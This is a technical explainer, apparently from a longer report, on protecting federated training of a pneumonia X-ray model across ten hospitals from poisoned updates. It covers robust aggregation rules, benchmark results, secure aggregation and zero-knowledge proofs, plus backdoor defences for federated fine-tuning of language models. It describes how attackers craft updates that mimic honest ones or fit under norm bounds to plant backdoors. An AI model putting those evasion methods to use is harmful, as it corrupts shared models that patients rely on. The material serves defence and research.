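The coordinator first rescales every update to the length of the reference, so an attacker gains nothing by scaling its own. If the updates from Hospitals C, D and G have cosine similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.3 with the reference, C's update counts four times as much as D's, and G's doesn't count.

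FLTrust is the only one of the seventeen defences that doesn't need an honest majority. It relies instead on the reference data, which can be small. *FUSE* (2026), another screening method, uses 20 trusted examples per class, which would be 40 X-rays for a model that distinguishes pneumonia from no pneumonia.

*BackFed*, a 2025 benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, argues that letting the coordinator hold clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. This is a serious objection for data on people's phones, but ten hospitals could probably assemble a few dozen X-rays from a public collection or from consenting patients. Making that small dataset represent every hospital's patients is harder. If it contains only adults, an honest children's hospital may get a low score. Anyone who can change the dataset's labels can also change the weight given to every hospital's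 update.

### Attacks that resemble honest variation

An attacker who knows that the coordinator screens updates can design one that passes. Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe several ways researchers have done this. Some attacks estimate how much honest updates normally vary and stay within that range. Others search for the most harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the honest ones are from each other. In a "mimic" attack, the hostile partner copies an honest partner's update, which gives that partner's data too much influence. Screening can't distinguish the copy from an honest update because their numbers are identical.

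Such attacks work partly because models have so many parameters. Suppose the honest values for each of a million parameters vary as in the example above. A typical honest update then differs from the average by about 0.115 per parameter, which gives a total distance of about 115. A hostile update that differs by 0.1 on every parameter is 100 from the average, closer than a typical honest one. Honest deviations largely cancel when the coordinator averages the updates, but the attacker can choose deviations that all serve the same purpose.

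The strongest versions of the attack assume the attacker can read the honest partners' updates. An intruder at Hospital G normally receives only the combined model, so they would have to use the hospital's own data to estimate how much honest updates vary.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against their 17 defences on two image datasets, using two training methods and both similar and dissimilar data, making 2,040 combinations. All partners took part in every round, as the ten hospitals do. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, the attacks that reduced accuracy most included several that imitate the statistics of honest updates. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, cruder methods such as random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging. A coordinator therefore can't assume that a capable attacker will always be subtle, or that simple attacks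 no longer work.

A rule based on distance would miss some attacks. *Fairis* (2026) deals with attacks on a model's fairness, which make the model treat some groups worse than others while its overall accuracy stays almost the same. At the ten hospitals, the shared model might start to miss pneumonia in one group of patients. The poisoned updates are within the normal range of honest ones in both size and predictions, so *Fairis* weights updates by a fairness score.

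### How the rules performed against backdoors

Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared many of these rules under the same conditions in *BackFed*. For CIFAR-10, they simulated 100 partners with dissimilar data, drew ten at random in each round and let an attacker control 10% of the partners. So on average, one of the ten updates in a round was hostile, the same share as in the hospital example. They also used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, with 3,550 partners and 30 per round.

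In the main tests, the attackers poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples for 300 rounds after the model had finished its normal training. In a separate test, they took part in only one round and sent greatly enlarged updates. The table shows the percentage of images containing the trigger on which the backdoor worked. For repeated attacks, this is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

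| Rule | Fixed mark, repeated (CIFAR-10) | Fixed mark, repeated (FEMNIST) | Rare inputs, repeated (FEMNIST) | Fixed mark, one enlarged update (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 65.2 | 91.6 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 26.4 | 88.5 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 85.6 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 0.2 | 96.5 | 75.8 |

As expected from the arithmetic, norm clipping stopped the single enlarged update completely but made little difference to repeated attacks. The trimmed mean also stopped the enlarged update, but repeated attacks succeeded more often with it than with a plain average. Dao and colleagues explain that poisoned training data produces updates that differ only subtly from honest ones, which leaves these rules little to remove. They don't explain why trimming made repeated attacks more successful, but it may have removed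 honest values that would have counteracted the attack, as in the one-parameter example.

The median did have one advantage on CIFAR-10, where the fixed-mark backdoor faded faster after the attack stopped. The backdoor kept working more than half the time for only six rounds with the median, compared with 263 with plain averaging.

Krum was the most effective of these rules against repeated attacks with a fixed mark. It failed against the enlarged updates because several attackers sent them together. Their updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, so Krum selected one of them. This failure is less likely with a single compromised hospital. Krum also failed on FEMNIST when the trigger was a rare kind of input instead of an added mark. A comparable attack on the hospitals would make the model mislabel X-rays that show an unusual condition.

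Another rule, Robust Learning Rate, reverses the change to a parameter when too few partners' updates move it in the same direction. On FEMNIST, it held the success rate of both kinds of attack in the table to 0.2% or less. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of the fixed-mark attack averaged 11.3% but peaked at 100%.

None of the rules reliably stopped triggers that the attacker had optimised using the shared model. The strongest of these attacks, IBA, succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 against every rule in the table. However, its trigger worked on up to 60% of the test images before any poisoning began, because it exploited weaknesses the model already had. Better screening wouldn't remove that part of the attack.

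### How often screening rejects honest partners

Dao and colleagues also tested methods that try to identify hostile updates. They measured precision, the share of rejected updates that were really hostile, and recall, the share of hostile updates that the method rejected. These are the results for the fixed mark on CIFAR-10, where the backdoor worked 58.2% of the time with plain averaging:

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
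|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 |
| FLDetector | 40.0 | 20.0 | 51.9 |
| RFLBAT | 26.3 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 10.7 | 66.6 | 81.6 |
| DeepSight | 6.7 | 10.4 | 68.2 |
| FLAME | 4.1 | 11.5 | 84.2 |

These figures cover only rounds with at least one attacker. In such rounds, about 15% of the updates would be hostile on average, so a coordinator that rejected updates at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME, which groups updates by direction and keeps the largest group, had a precision of about 4%, meaning that about 96% of the updates it rejected were honest. The backdoor also worked more often with FLAME than with no defence.

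High recall can also be misleading. Against three other attacks, BackdoorIndicator found more than 99% of the hostile updates, but only about 14% of the updates it flagged were hostile. Rejecting every update would give much the same result.

Multi-Krum's figures are better, but the researchers supplied it with the number of hostile updates in each round, which a real coordinator wouldn't know. Even with this information, about one in six of the updates it rejected came from an honest partner. Dao and colleagues write that Multi-Krum kept the backdoor below 20% against the rare-input attack, but their table gives 35.4%.

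Published claims about individual attacks and defences need some caution. Dao and colleagues found programming errors in several attacks, one of which became much weaker when they corrected an error in how it handled images. A later version of *BackFed*, on the ICLR 2026 conference website, reports that several popular methods achieve limited results under standard conditions and that some defences severely reduce the model's accuracy. It also finds that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training time that a deadline for each round could exclude them. A deadline would probably help less against a hospital with a fast server and a small dataset. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) warn that flawed experimental setups have created "a false sense of security" about defences.

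### Fine-tuning language models

Partners that adapt a language model together usually train only a LoRA adapter, the small add-on that also reduces the computation needed for proofs of training. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), the partners and the coordinator then exchange only the adapter's parameters. The coordinator has far fewer numbers to check, but they are harder to compare.

Training starts with random numbers in one of the adapter's two thin matrices, $A$, and zeros in the other, $B$. Partners that start from different random numbers can learn the same behaviour but end up with very different entries in $B$. A rule that measures distances between those entries may then flag honest partners as outliers.

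*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that traditional statistical defences fail for such adapters, but that honest and malicious updates form recognisably different patterns. The coordinator uses a classifier trained to tell them apart, and suppresses suspicious updates before combining the rest.

The developers name three limits to this approach. Partners must start from the same random numbers that the developers used when they trained the classifier, which may be hard to guarantee. The classifier doesn't transfer well to other language models, or even to a different saved version of the same model. It may become less reliable over a long project, because updates change as the shared model improves. A coordinator would therefore need to train a classifier for each project and probably retrain it during the project. It would also need examples of malicious updates, and a new attack might not resemble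 them.

*ProtegoFed* addresses the case where poisoned examples are scattered across many partners' data. This poisoning is hard to detect with any rule that compares partners, because if most of them hold a little poisoned text, no single update stands out.

### A mathematical limit on robust training

Better rules can't fully solve these problems. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) proved that the share of hostile partners any method can tolerate depends on how much the honest ones disagree.

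They describe disagreement with two numbers, $G$ and $B$. Let $\nabla L_i(w)$ be the gradient that partner $i$ computes from all its data for the model $w$, and $\nabla L_H(w)$ the average gradient of the set $H$ of honest partners. For every possible model $w$, the honest partners must satisfy

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\big\|\nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\big\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2\,\big\|\nabla L_H(w)\big\|^2.$$

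The left side is the average squared distance between a partner's gradient and the honest average. At the best shared model, the average gradient is zero, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains. $B$ limits how fast disagreement may grow as the average gradient gets longer. With $B=2$ and a small $G$, individual hospitals' gradients can differ from the average gradient by about twice its length.

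If $f$ of $n$ partners are hostile, a method can guarantee a useful result only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

With $B=0$, this is the familiar requirement that fewer than half the partners are hostile. With $B=2$, the limit is 1/6, so ten hospitals may tolerate one hostile member but not two. If $B$ is above about 2.8, they can't be sure of tolerating even one.

Below the limit, some error remains. Allouah and colleagues measure it as the difference in loss, on the honest partners' data, between the trained model and the best possible one. No method can guarantee an error smaller than

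$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2,$$

where $\mu$ describes how steeply the loss rises around its lowest point. The middle fraction shows the effect of each additional attacker. For ten hospitals it has these values:

| Disagreement | One hostile | Two hostile | Three hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B=0$ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| $B=1$ | 0.14 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| $B=2$ | 0.25 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
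| $B=3$ | no guarantee | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The error bound applies to simple models whose loss has a single lowest point. Neural networks don't have this property, but Allouah and colleagues derive a similar bound for them. It limits how close training can come to a point where the honest partners' average gradient is zero.

Known methods come close to these limits. If the coordinator first replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours and then applies a trimmed mean or Krum, the error falls to the same order as the theoretical minimum, but the method may fail at a lower share of attackers. Training may also slow down. With one hostile hospital in ten and $B=2$, the best possible rule guarantees only half the speed that training would have without the attacker. The researchers don't know whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

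They tested the theory with ten honest partners that each held images of only one handwritten digit. All four robust rules failed once more than a quarter of the partners were hostile, well below the traditional limit of one half. *ProDiGy* (2025) reports similar failures on CIFAR-10 with ten partners, three of them hostile. When the partners' data differed strongly, the worst-case accuracy of rival methods was often about 10%, no better than guessing among ten categories. *ProDiGy*'s own method also lost accuracy but remained considerably more accurate than the others.

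A consortium can't easily calculate its own limit, because $B$ depends on the honest partners' data and on every model that training might reach. Allouah and colleagues could only approximate it in their experiments. The theorem is still a reason not to assume that nine honest hospitals will always outvote one attacker.

### Why a hospital with unusual patients can look like an attacker

The theorem's proof also shows why screening can go wrong for an honest partner. Suppose one parameter matters almost only for a rare lung disease. Hospital A treats many patients with the disease, and its data pull the parameter towards 1, while Hospital J's data pull it equally strongly towards 0. The other eight hospitals have hardly any such patients, so each one's data pull it towards 0 only a hundredth as strongly.

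If Hospital J is the attacker, the best value for the nine honest hospitals is about 0.93, because Hospital A has nearly all the relevant evidence. If Hospital A is the attacker, the best value is 0. The coordinator receives the same ten updates in both cases, so any value it chooses will be wrong in at least one. No statistic computed from the updates can fix this, because they don't contain the information needed to tell which hospital is the attacker.

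Most screening rules would treat Hospital A as the outlier. The median would keep the parameter close to the other hospitals' values. Krum and cosine screening might discard Hospital A's entire update, including the parts unrelated to the rare disease. The shared model then wouldn't learn to recognise the disease, Hospital A's error would stay high, and its next update would be just as unusual. Hospital A might therefore be excluded round after round, even though it could teach the model the most about the disease.

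Some training methods do the opposite and give more weight to partners for which the model performs badly. This helps Hospital A, but it also rewards an attacker who produces a high error on purpose. *FUSE* combines this kind of training with screening and separately checks whether the screening keeps honest partners with high errors. A consortium should run the same check on its own screening before relying on it. It could count how often the rule rejects each hospital in trial rounds, while it has good reason to believe that all ten are honest.

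With only ten partners, the coordinator can also investigate a suspicious update instead of rejecting it automatically. It could clip the update for now and ask Hospital A whether it has unusual patients, a new scanner or a recent change in how it labels images. An auditor could then check a sample of the hospital's registered X-rays.

The coordinator should be careful about how it asks a hospital about its updates. Lesaignoux and colleagues keep their screening decisions secret, even from the partners concerned, because an attacker could use them to adjust later updates until they pass. An honest hospital needs to know that its updates are being rejected, but an intruder reading its messages would find out too. A phone call to the radiology department would be safer than an automatic notice to the hospital's server.

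## How can updates be checked when encryption hides them?

All of these screening methods require the coordinator to read each partner's update, which can reveal a lot about the partner's training data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstructed sensitive training data from updates alone. Hospitals with a duty of confidentiality may therefore insist on secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the coordinator.

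### Random masks that cancel

In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of partners agrees on a secret random number for every parameter. One partner adds this number, called a mask, to its update, and the other subtracts it from its own. The masks hide the individual updates but cancel out when the updates are added together.

Suppose Hospitals A, C and G have updates of 5, 7 and 9 for one parameter. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits and adding 100 to a negative result. A and C agree on the mask 31, A and G on 58, and C and G on 12.

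| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +31 +58 | 94 |
| C | 7 | −31 +12 | 88 |
| G | 9 | −58 −12 | 39 |
| Sum | 21 | 0 | 221, which becomes 21 |

For any number of partners, partner $k$ sends

$$y_k = \Delta_k + \sum_{j>k} m_{kj} - \sum_{j<k} m_{jk} \pmod M,$$

where $m_{kj}$ is the mask that partners $k$ and $j$ share and $M$ is the modulus. Every mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The coordinator can't learn anything about Hospital A's update from the 94, because every possible update would produce a 94 with some equally likely choice of masks.

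Two hospitals can generate a million masks from one short shared secret, which each feeds into the same random number generator, instead of exchanging the masks themselves. But if Hospital C loses its connection before sending its masked update, its masks stay in the other hospitals' numbers and the sum is useless. The protocols therefore have the remaining partners help reconstruct the missing masks.

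The coordinator can't screen individual updates when encryption hides them. The numbers 94, 88 and 39 look random whether the updates are honest or hostile. If Hospital G enlarged its update tenfold, the coordinator might notice that the sum was strange. It could also test the combined model on its own X-rays and discard the whole round, but it wouldn't know which hospital to exclude.

Hospital G could even spoil the sum without changing its update, by subtracting a different mask from the one it agreed with Hospital A. Lycklama and colleagues note that the original protocol guaranteed the updates' privacy but not a correct sum. They also consider rules such as Krum too resource-intensive to run on encrypted updates, because this would require general-purpose methods for computing on hidden data.

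### Committing to an update and proving its size

A norm bound is much easier to check under encryption, because it concerns one update at a time. The procedure for Hospital C would be as follows:

1. The hospital trains, shrinks its update to the agreed limit if necessary, and converts the entries to whole numbers.
2. It sends the coordinator commitments to these numbers.
3. It proves in zero knowledge that the committed numbers are within the limit.
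4. It masks the update and proves that the masked version contains the same numbers.
5. The coordinator checks both proofs and adds up the masked updates that passed.

Without the fourth step, an intruder at Hospital G could commit to a list of zeros, validly prove that it was within the limit, and then send a masked update a thousand times too large.

The commitments usually have the form

$$\mathrm{Com}(v, r) = g^{v} h^{r},$$

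where $v$ is the hidden number, $r$ is a random number, and $g$ and $h$ are public values from a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work out the exponents. Multiplying two such commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their contents, since $g^{v_1}h^{r_1} \cdot g^{v_2}h^{r_2} = g^{v_1+v_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$. The coordinator can therefore do arithmetic on numbers that it can't read.

For the third step, Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a theorem from number theory, which states that every whole number from zero upwards is the sum of four squares. To prove that $x$ is no larger than a limit $B$, the hospital finds four numbers that satisfy

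$$B^2 - x^2 = a^2 + b^2 + c^2 + d^2.$$

With a limit of 10 and an entry of 7, the four squares must add up to $10^2 - 7^2 = 51$, and $7^2 + 1^2 + 1^2 + 0^2 = 51$ works. With an entry of 11, they would have to add up to $10^2 - 11^2 = -21$, which is impossible. But the proof system works modulo a large prime, where −21 is the same as a very large positive number. The hospital must therefore also prove that the entry and the four numbers being squared are small enough that the arithmetic doesn't wrap around.

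The same method works for the length of a whole update. The hospital replaces $x^2$ with the sum of all the squared entries, and four extra numbers are enough however many entries the update has. A limit on the largest entry takes more work, since every entry needs its own set of squares. In Ma and colleagues' tests with about 16,000 parameters, proving the limit on length took 2.1 seconds and proving the limit on every entry took 5.8 seconds.

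The fourth step could also require a lot of computation, because a hospital would have to prove that it had generated a long list of masks correctly. Lycklama and colleagues found that this proof isn't necessary. In their system, RoFL, the proofs of size apply directly to the commitments that the coordinator adds up, so it is enough to check that the masks in all the commitments sum to the total that the coordinator removes at the end.

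The coordinator also has to choose a length limit without seeing any updates. Lycklama and colleagues suggest that the partners report the lengths of their updates and that the coordinator set the limit at 1.5 times the median. Nobody needs to verify the reports, because a few false ones can't move the median far. The limit falls as honest updates shrink during training. The coordinator learns how long each update is, but the researchers think this reduces the partners' privacy only slightly.

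### Checking a sample of the entries

Proving that every entry in an update to a million-parameter model is within a limit takes a million small proofs. RoFL can reduce this number by checking a random sample of the entries, much as a coordinator can repeat a random sample of training steps.

The chance of missing a violation follows the same formula. If a fraction $q$ of the entries breaks the limit, $k$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-q)^k$. If 0.5% of the entries in Hospital G's update are too large and the coordinator checks 3,675, the probability is

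$$0.995^{3675} \approx 10^{-8},$$

or one in 100 million. This result doesn't depend on the size of the model. The sample is less than 0.4% of a million parameters and less than 0.004% of 100 million.

Here too, the hospital must commit before it learns what the coordinator will check, but an intruder could still exceed the limit in just a few entries. If 100 entries out of a million are too large, a sample of 3,675 entries will miss all of them 69% of the time, and those entries could be enormous. Limiting the length of the whole update prevents this, because every entry counts towards the length.

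### From RoFL to RiseFL

RoFL showed in 2021 that a single server could enforce norm bounds on encrypted updates. If a partner's proof fails, the server discards the update and marks the partner as corrupt. According to Ma and colleagues, however, RoFL doesn't guarantee a correct sum if a partner misbehaves in other ways, and the server may have to abandon the round. An intruder at Hospital G could use this to delay the whole project.

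In EIFFeL (2022), the partners check one another's updates. Each partner splits its update into secret shares, pieces that individually reveal nothing, and distributes them to the others. Together they can test the update against almost any rule. Ma and colleagues note that the work for each partner grows with the square of the number of partners, which makes EIFFeL impractical for thousands of phones. This growth would be less of a problem for ten hospitals.

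ACORN (2023) uses much shorter proofs than RoFL. Its basic version also has to stop when it detects cheating, but a second version, ACORN-robust, identifies cheating partners and removes their updates. This takes many rounds of messages between the server and the partners. RiseFL (2024) uses zero-knowledge proofs to check constraints on each update. Lesaignoux and colleagues observe that RiseFL doesn't verify decisions to exclude outliers, which depend on comparing updates with one another.

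### Armadillo

Ma and colleagues designed Armadillo to remove cheating partners as ACORN-robust does, but with fewer exchanges. They aim for "disruption resistance", which means malicious partners can influence the sum only through the updates they submit, and only within the agreed limits.

Armadillo doesn't use masks that cancel in pairs. Each partner encrypts its update with its own key:

$$y_k = A s_k + e_k + c\,\Delta_k.$$

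Here $s_k$ is a secret key of 256 random numbers, and $A$ is a public matrix that stretches the key into a mask as long as the update. The small random errors $e_k$ prevent anyone from recovering the key with ordinary algebra, and $c$ is a large constant that keeps the update separate from the errors. Adding up the encrypted updates gives

$$\sum_k y_k = A\sum_k s_k + \sum_k e_k + c\sum_k \Delta_k.$$

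The coordinator can decrypt this total if it knows the sum of the keys. Suppose the updates are again 5, 7 and 9, the errors are 3, −1 and 2, and $c$ is 1,000. Removing the keys leaves 21,004. The coordinator rounds this to 21,000 and divides by 1,000 to get 21.

The partners therefore only have to add up their keys in secret, and the keys are far shorter than the updates. Each partner splits its key into shares and gives one to every member of a randomly chosen committee of partners. Anyone with enough of the shares can recover the key, but a small number reveals nothing about it. Each committee member then adds up the shares it has received, and the totals are shares of the summed key.

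#### The three exchanges

1. Every partner sends the coordinator its encrypted update, its commitments and proofs, and an encrypted share for each committee member. The coordinator drops any partner whose proofs fail.
2. The coordinator forwards the shares. Each committee member decrypts its own shares and compares them with the partners' commitments. If a share doesn't match, the member sends a complaint.
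3. The coordinator checks the complaints and announces the final list of partners. The committee members add up the shares of exactly these partners and return the totals, from which the coordinator recovers the summed key and decrypts the sum.

The proofs in the first exchange cover the size of the update, the encryption, the size of the errors and the splitting of the key. The limit on the errors is as important as the limit on the update. Without it, Hospital G in the example with $c = 1{,}000$ could commit to an honest 9 and add an "error" of 400,000, which would increase the decrypted sum by 400.

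Armadillo needs the complaints because a malicious partner could give a correct share to one committee member and a false one to another. Only the first member would then include that partner in its total, so the two totals would be inconsistent. But a malicious committee member could also accuse an honest partner. A complaint about a false share must therefore include the decrypted share and a proof that the member decrypted it correctly. The coordinator can correct wrong totals that members return at the end, as long as there aren't too many.

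Complaints create a risk because they reveal what a share contained. Someone working with the coordinator could copy Hospital C's encrypted shares, submit them under another name and wait for the committee to complain. To prevent this, Armadillo ties each encrypted share to one aggregation, one sender and one recipient. A copy sent under a different name is invalid, and a committee member can report it without revealing its contents. The committee members also stop if the coordinator forwards shares from too few partners, since a sum that included only one hospital's update would reveal that update.

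#### Costs

The team measured these costs on an Apple M4 processor:

| | About 1,000 parameters | About 16,000 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for each partner | 1.1 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Data sent by each partner | 166 KB | 660 KB |
| Coordinator's extra time per partner | 3 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |

In Armadillo, a partner spends most of its time on proofs and does about 1.6 times as much computation as in ACORN-robust. But Armadillo needs three exchanges, while ACORN-robust usually needs between 9 and 13. In simulations with 1,000 partners, Armadillo took 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust took at least 203 to 341. The ACORN-robust figures are partly estimates, because its designers never implemented it and Ma and colleagues reconstructed its costs from the published description.

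Nearly all of the difference is waiting time. If a protocol can tolerate losing 10% of the partners, it can lose about 3.3% in each of three exchanges but only about 1.1% in each of nine. With nine exchanges, the server therefore has to wait longer for the slowest phones each time. Ten hospitals with reliable connections would gain much less from fewer exchanges.

#### Would it suit ten hospitals?

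Armadillo's tests stop at about 16,000 parameters, and the paper excludes very large models from its scope. If the time grew in proportion to model size, an adapter with 65,536 numbers, like the one in the earlier LoRA example, would take a hospital about a minute. An image model with ten million parameters would take about two and a half hours on a single processor core, and its encrypted update would fill 320 megabytes. That might be acceptable for a model the hospitals update weekly, although models of either size would need new security settings.

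The committee is a bigger problem, because it had 512 members in the tests. All ten hospitals could serve on a committee if each shared the 256 numbers of its key separately, instead of packing them into one set of shares as Armadillo does. Such a committee would meet the researchers' conditions for working with two malicious members, but their tests didn't cover this arrangement.

A small consortium could keep far more detail in each update. Armadillo has to leave room for the sum of up to 5,000 updates, so it limits every entry to whole numbers between −6 and 6, which is very coarse. Ten hospitals could use the same space for whole numbers between about −3,000 and 3,000.

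### Testing updates on other partners' data

A norm bound doesn't show whether an update improves the model. In *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025), partners use their own private data to test one another's updates, without revealing the updates or the data.

Secure multi-party computation lets several computers jointly calculate a result from secret shares. A hospital could split the number 7 into 45, 81 and 81, which add up to 207, or 7 modulo 100, and send one piece to each of three computers. No computer can work out the 7 from its own piece, but together they can add and multiply numbers shared this way, and even run a neural network on hidden images.

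Each partner sends these computers shares of its update and of a random sample of its training data. If the consortium allows for $m$ malicious partners, the computers choose $2m+1$ partners at random to supply the test data for each update. They measure how much the update changes the model's accuracy on each partner's data, drop the most extreme results and average the rest to get the update's score. They then remove the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. Each update's norm must also fall within a bound based on the median norm.

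Suppose the ten hospitals allow for two malicious members. Five hospitals supply test data for Hospital D's update. The update changes accuracy by +3, +2, +2 and +1 percentage points on the data from four of them. The fifth is Hospital G, where the intruder has tampered with the test images to produce a result of −100. The computers drop the highest and lowest results and average the remaining three, which gives about +1.7.

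If two of the five were malicious, one of the false results would remain and pull the average far below zero. With two malicious hospitals among ten, a random choice of five includes both 22% of the time. The rule also removes two updates every round, so if Hospital G is the only attacker, at least one of them comes from an honest hospital.

Choi and colleagues tested the system with 100 partners, ten of them malicious. They let the attackers set their own test results to the most harmful values possible, which a real attacker could not always do. On CIFAR-10, the shared model reached 73% accuracy after 500 rounds under an attack designed against this defence. The best rival rule reached 29% when facing an attack designed against that rule. All the rules performed about equally well against simpler attacks.

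The data for these tests can also change as the partners' data change. In one experiment, groups of partners switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. Rules with limits based on the old data rejected the new updates, while the model trained with SLVR kept improving. The researchers turned off SLVR's norm bound for this experiment, so it doesn't show how well the complete system would adapt.

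All the attacks in the main tests aimed to reduce accuracy. A backdoored update could still score well, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could put backdoored examples into the test data to raise the scores of their own updates.

The hospitals would also have to send some of their X-rays off site, though only as secret shares. In the researchers' trial with three computers, any two working together could reconstruct both the X-rays and the updates. The hospitals would need three operators who were unlikely to collude, and an intruder shouldn't be able to break easily into two of their systems.

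### Proving that the coordinator excluded updates correctly

Lesaignoux and colleagues address a different problem, that of checking the coordinator's screening. In their 2026 protocol, the coordinator receives every update in plaintext, but the updates stay hidden from everyone else. The coordinator applies the cosine screening described earlier, then proves to the partners or an outside auditor that it did so correctly.

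Each hospital scales its update to length 1. It publishes a signed commitment to every entry and to the original length, and gives the coordinator the numbers needed to open them. The coordinator works out the average $\bar\Delta$ of the scaled updates and proves for each hospital whether the cosine similarity reaches the threshold $\theta$. Divisions and square roots are expensive to prove, so it uses an equivalent pair of conditions:

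$$\langle \bar\Delta, \Delta_k\rangle^2 \ge \theta^2\,\|\bar\Delta\|^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar\Delta, \Delta_k\rangle \ge 0.$$

The second condition is necessary because squaring removes the minus sign. With a threshold of 0.9, an update with a cosine of −0.95 points in nearly the opposite direction, but its squared cosine, about 0.90, is still greater than the squared threshold of 0.81.

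For each hospital, the coordinator commits to a 1 if it accepts the update and a 0 if it doesn't. It multiplies the update by this hidden number and proves that the published average is correct. An auditor can't see which hospitals the coordinator excluded, or how many. But the auditor builds the statement to be proved from the full list of signed commitments, so the coordinator can't omit Hospital C from the proof undetected.

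The similarity test ignores each update's original length, but the average of the accepted updates uses it, so a consortium that adopted this protocol should add a norm bound. It should also require the hospitals to prove that they scaled their updates correctly, because otherwise a hospital and the coordinator could cheat together. The researchers estimate that this would roughly triple the checking time.

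The tests covered three datasets and six attacks, none of which planted a backdoor, with 10% to 40% of the partners malicious. The method lost an average of 2.67 percentage points of accuracy compared with training without an attack. An earlier method from the same research group lost 1.82 points, but its steps are too complex to prove efficiently. The median lost 2.82 points and Krum lost 4.14.

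Lesaignoux and colleagues report that their prototype produced and checked proofs within minutes, and that the proofs took up hundreds of megabytes. For larger projects they give estimates based on the number of operations:

| Parameters | Partners | Producing the proofs | Checking them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 359 seconds | 84 seconds |
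| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

### Who sees what, and who must not collude

| Design | What the coordinator learns | Who must not collude | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | the sum, and whether each update is within the limit | the coordinator and a large share of the partners | size of each update |
| Armadillo | the sum, and whether each update is within the limit | the coordinator and a large share of the committee | size of each update |
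| SLVR | the sum | a majority of the computers that hold the shares | size, and accuracy on other partners' data |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | every update | the coordinator and anyone who shouldn't see the updates | the coordinator's similarity screening |

In Armadillo's test configuration, even if 76 of the 512 committee members pooled their shares with the coordinator, they would learn nothing about another partner's key. Members keep the same decryption keys for many rounds, so an intruder who later breaks into enough members' systems could read old updates the coordinator had stored. Ma and colleagues recommend that members either replace and erase their keys periodically or stay secure for as long as they use the same keys.

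Their privacy guarantee also assumes that the coordinator follows the protocol, though it may try to learn about the updates. RoFL claims to protect privacy even if the coordinator breaks the protocol. Ma and colleagues dispute this, arguing that the usual mathematical proof of privacy no longer works once partners commit to their updates and prove properties of them. They don't claim that such protection is impossible.

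Any system that reveals sums still leaks some information. If the coordinator colludes with Hospital G, it can subtract G's update and learn the sum of the other nine. If Hospital D misses a round, the coordinator can roughly estimate D's usual contribution by comparing the totals with and without it. A dishonest coordinator could also send the hospitals different models to isolate one hospital's contribution. The hospitals can detect this by comparing hashes of the models they received.

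With only ten partners, secure aggregation offers less privacy than it does among thousands of phones, and it prevents the coordinator from using most screening methods. If the hospitals can agree on a coordinator they trust to see their updates, the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues lets the coordinator screen updates by similarity and lets the hospitals verify the screening. If they can't, a norm bound is the most practical check.

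### A valid proof for a hostile update

An intruder at Hospital G can train a backdoor into the model, shrink the update to fit the agreed norm bound and let the hospital's software produce the commitments and proofs as usual. The proofs are valid because the update is within the bound. When Lycklama and colleagues gave an attacker control of one partner in every round, a backdoor for an unusual style of handwritten 7 worked half the time after 75 rounds, despite a norm bound. A proof of similarity screening has the same weakness, since it shows that the coordinator applied its threshold correctly but not that the accepted updates were harmless.

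Encryption also prevents the coordinator from examining an update that later seems suspicious. The commitments partly solve this problem if the hospitals store their updates and the random numbers used to make the commitments. The consortium can then require Hospital G to open an old commitment for an auditor, and neither the hospital nor the intruder can substitute a harmless update for the original.

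## What gets past the checks when a trusted partner is compromised?

An intruder at Hospital G can attack the hospital's signing key, its training software, its updates, its X-rays or the hardware that produces its attestation reports. No single check covers all five. The table assumes the intruder attacks only one of these and the coordinator can read the updates. "Yes" means the check would lead the coordinator to reject the hostile update.

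| What the intruder does | Signature | Attestation | Proof of training | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the signing key | Only if the hospital also sends its own update | Yes, if the coordinator accepts only Hospital G's chip | Yes, if the intruder can't register new data | Only if the numbers look unusual |
| Replaces the training software | No | Yes, if the change comes before the program loads | Yes | Only if the numbers look unusual |
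| Alters the update before signing | No | Yes, if the TEE itself hashes the update | Yes | Only if the numbers look unusual |
| Poisons the training data | No | Only if the change comes after registration and the report includes the registered root | Only if the change comes after registration | Only if the numbers look unusual |
| Subverts the attestation hardware | No | No, unless the report reveals a known flaw | Yes | Only if the numbers look unusual |

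Screening has the same entry in every row because it uses only the numbers in the update, and the coordinator may not be able to tell from them how the intruder produced the update. If secure aggregation hides the updates, the coordinator can check little more than their size.

### Keys, software, updates and hardware

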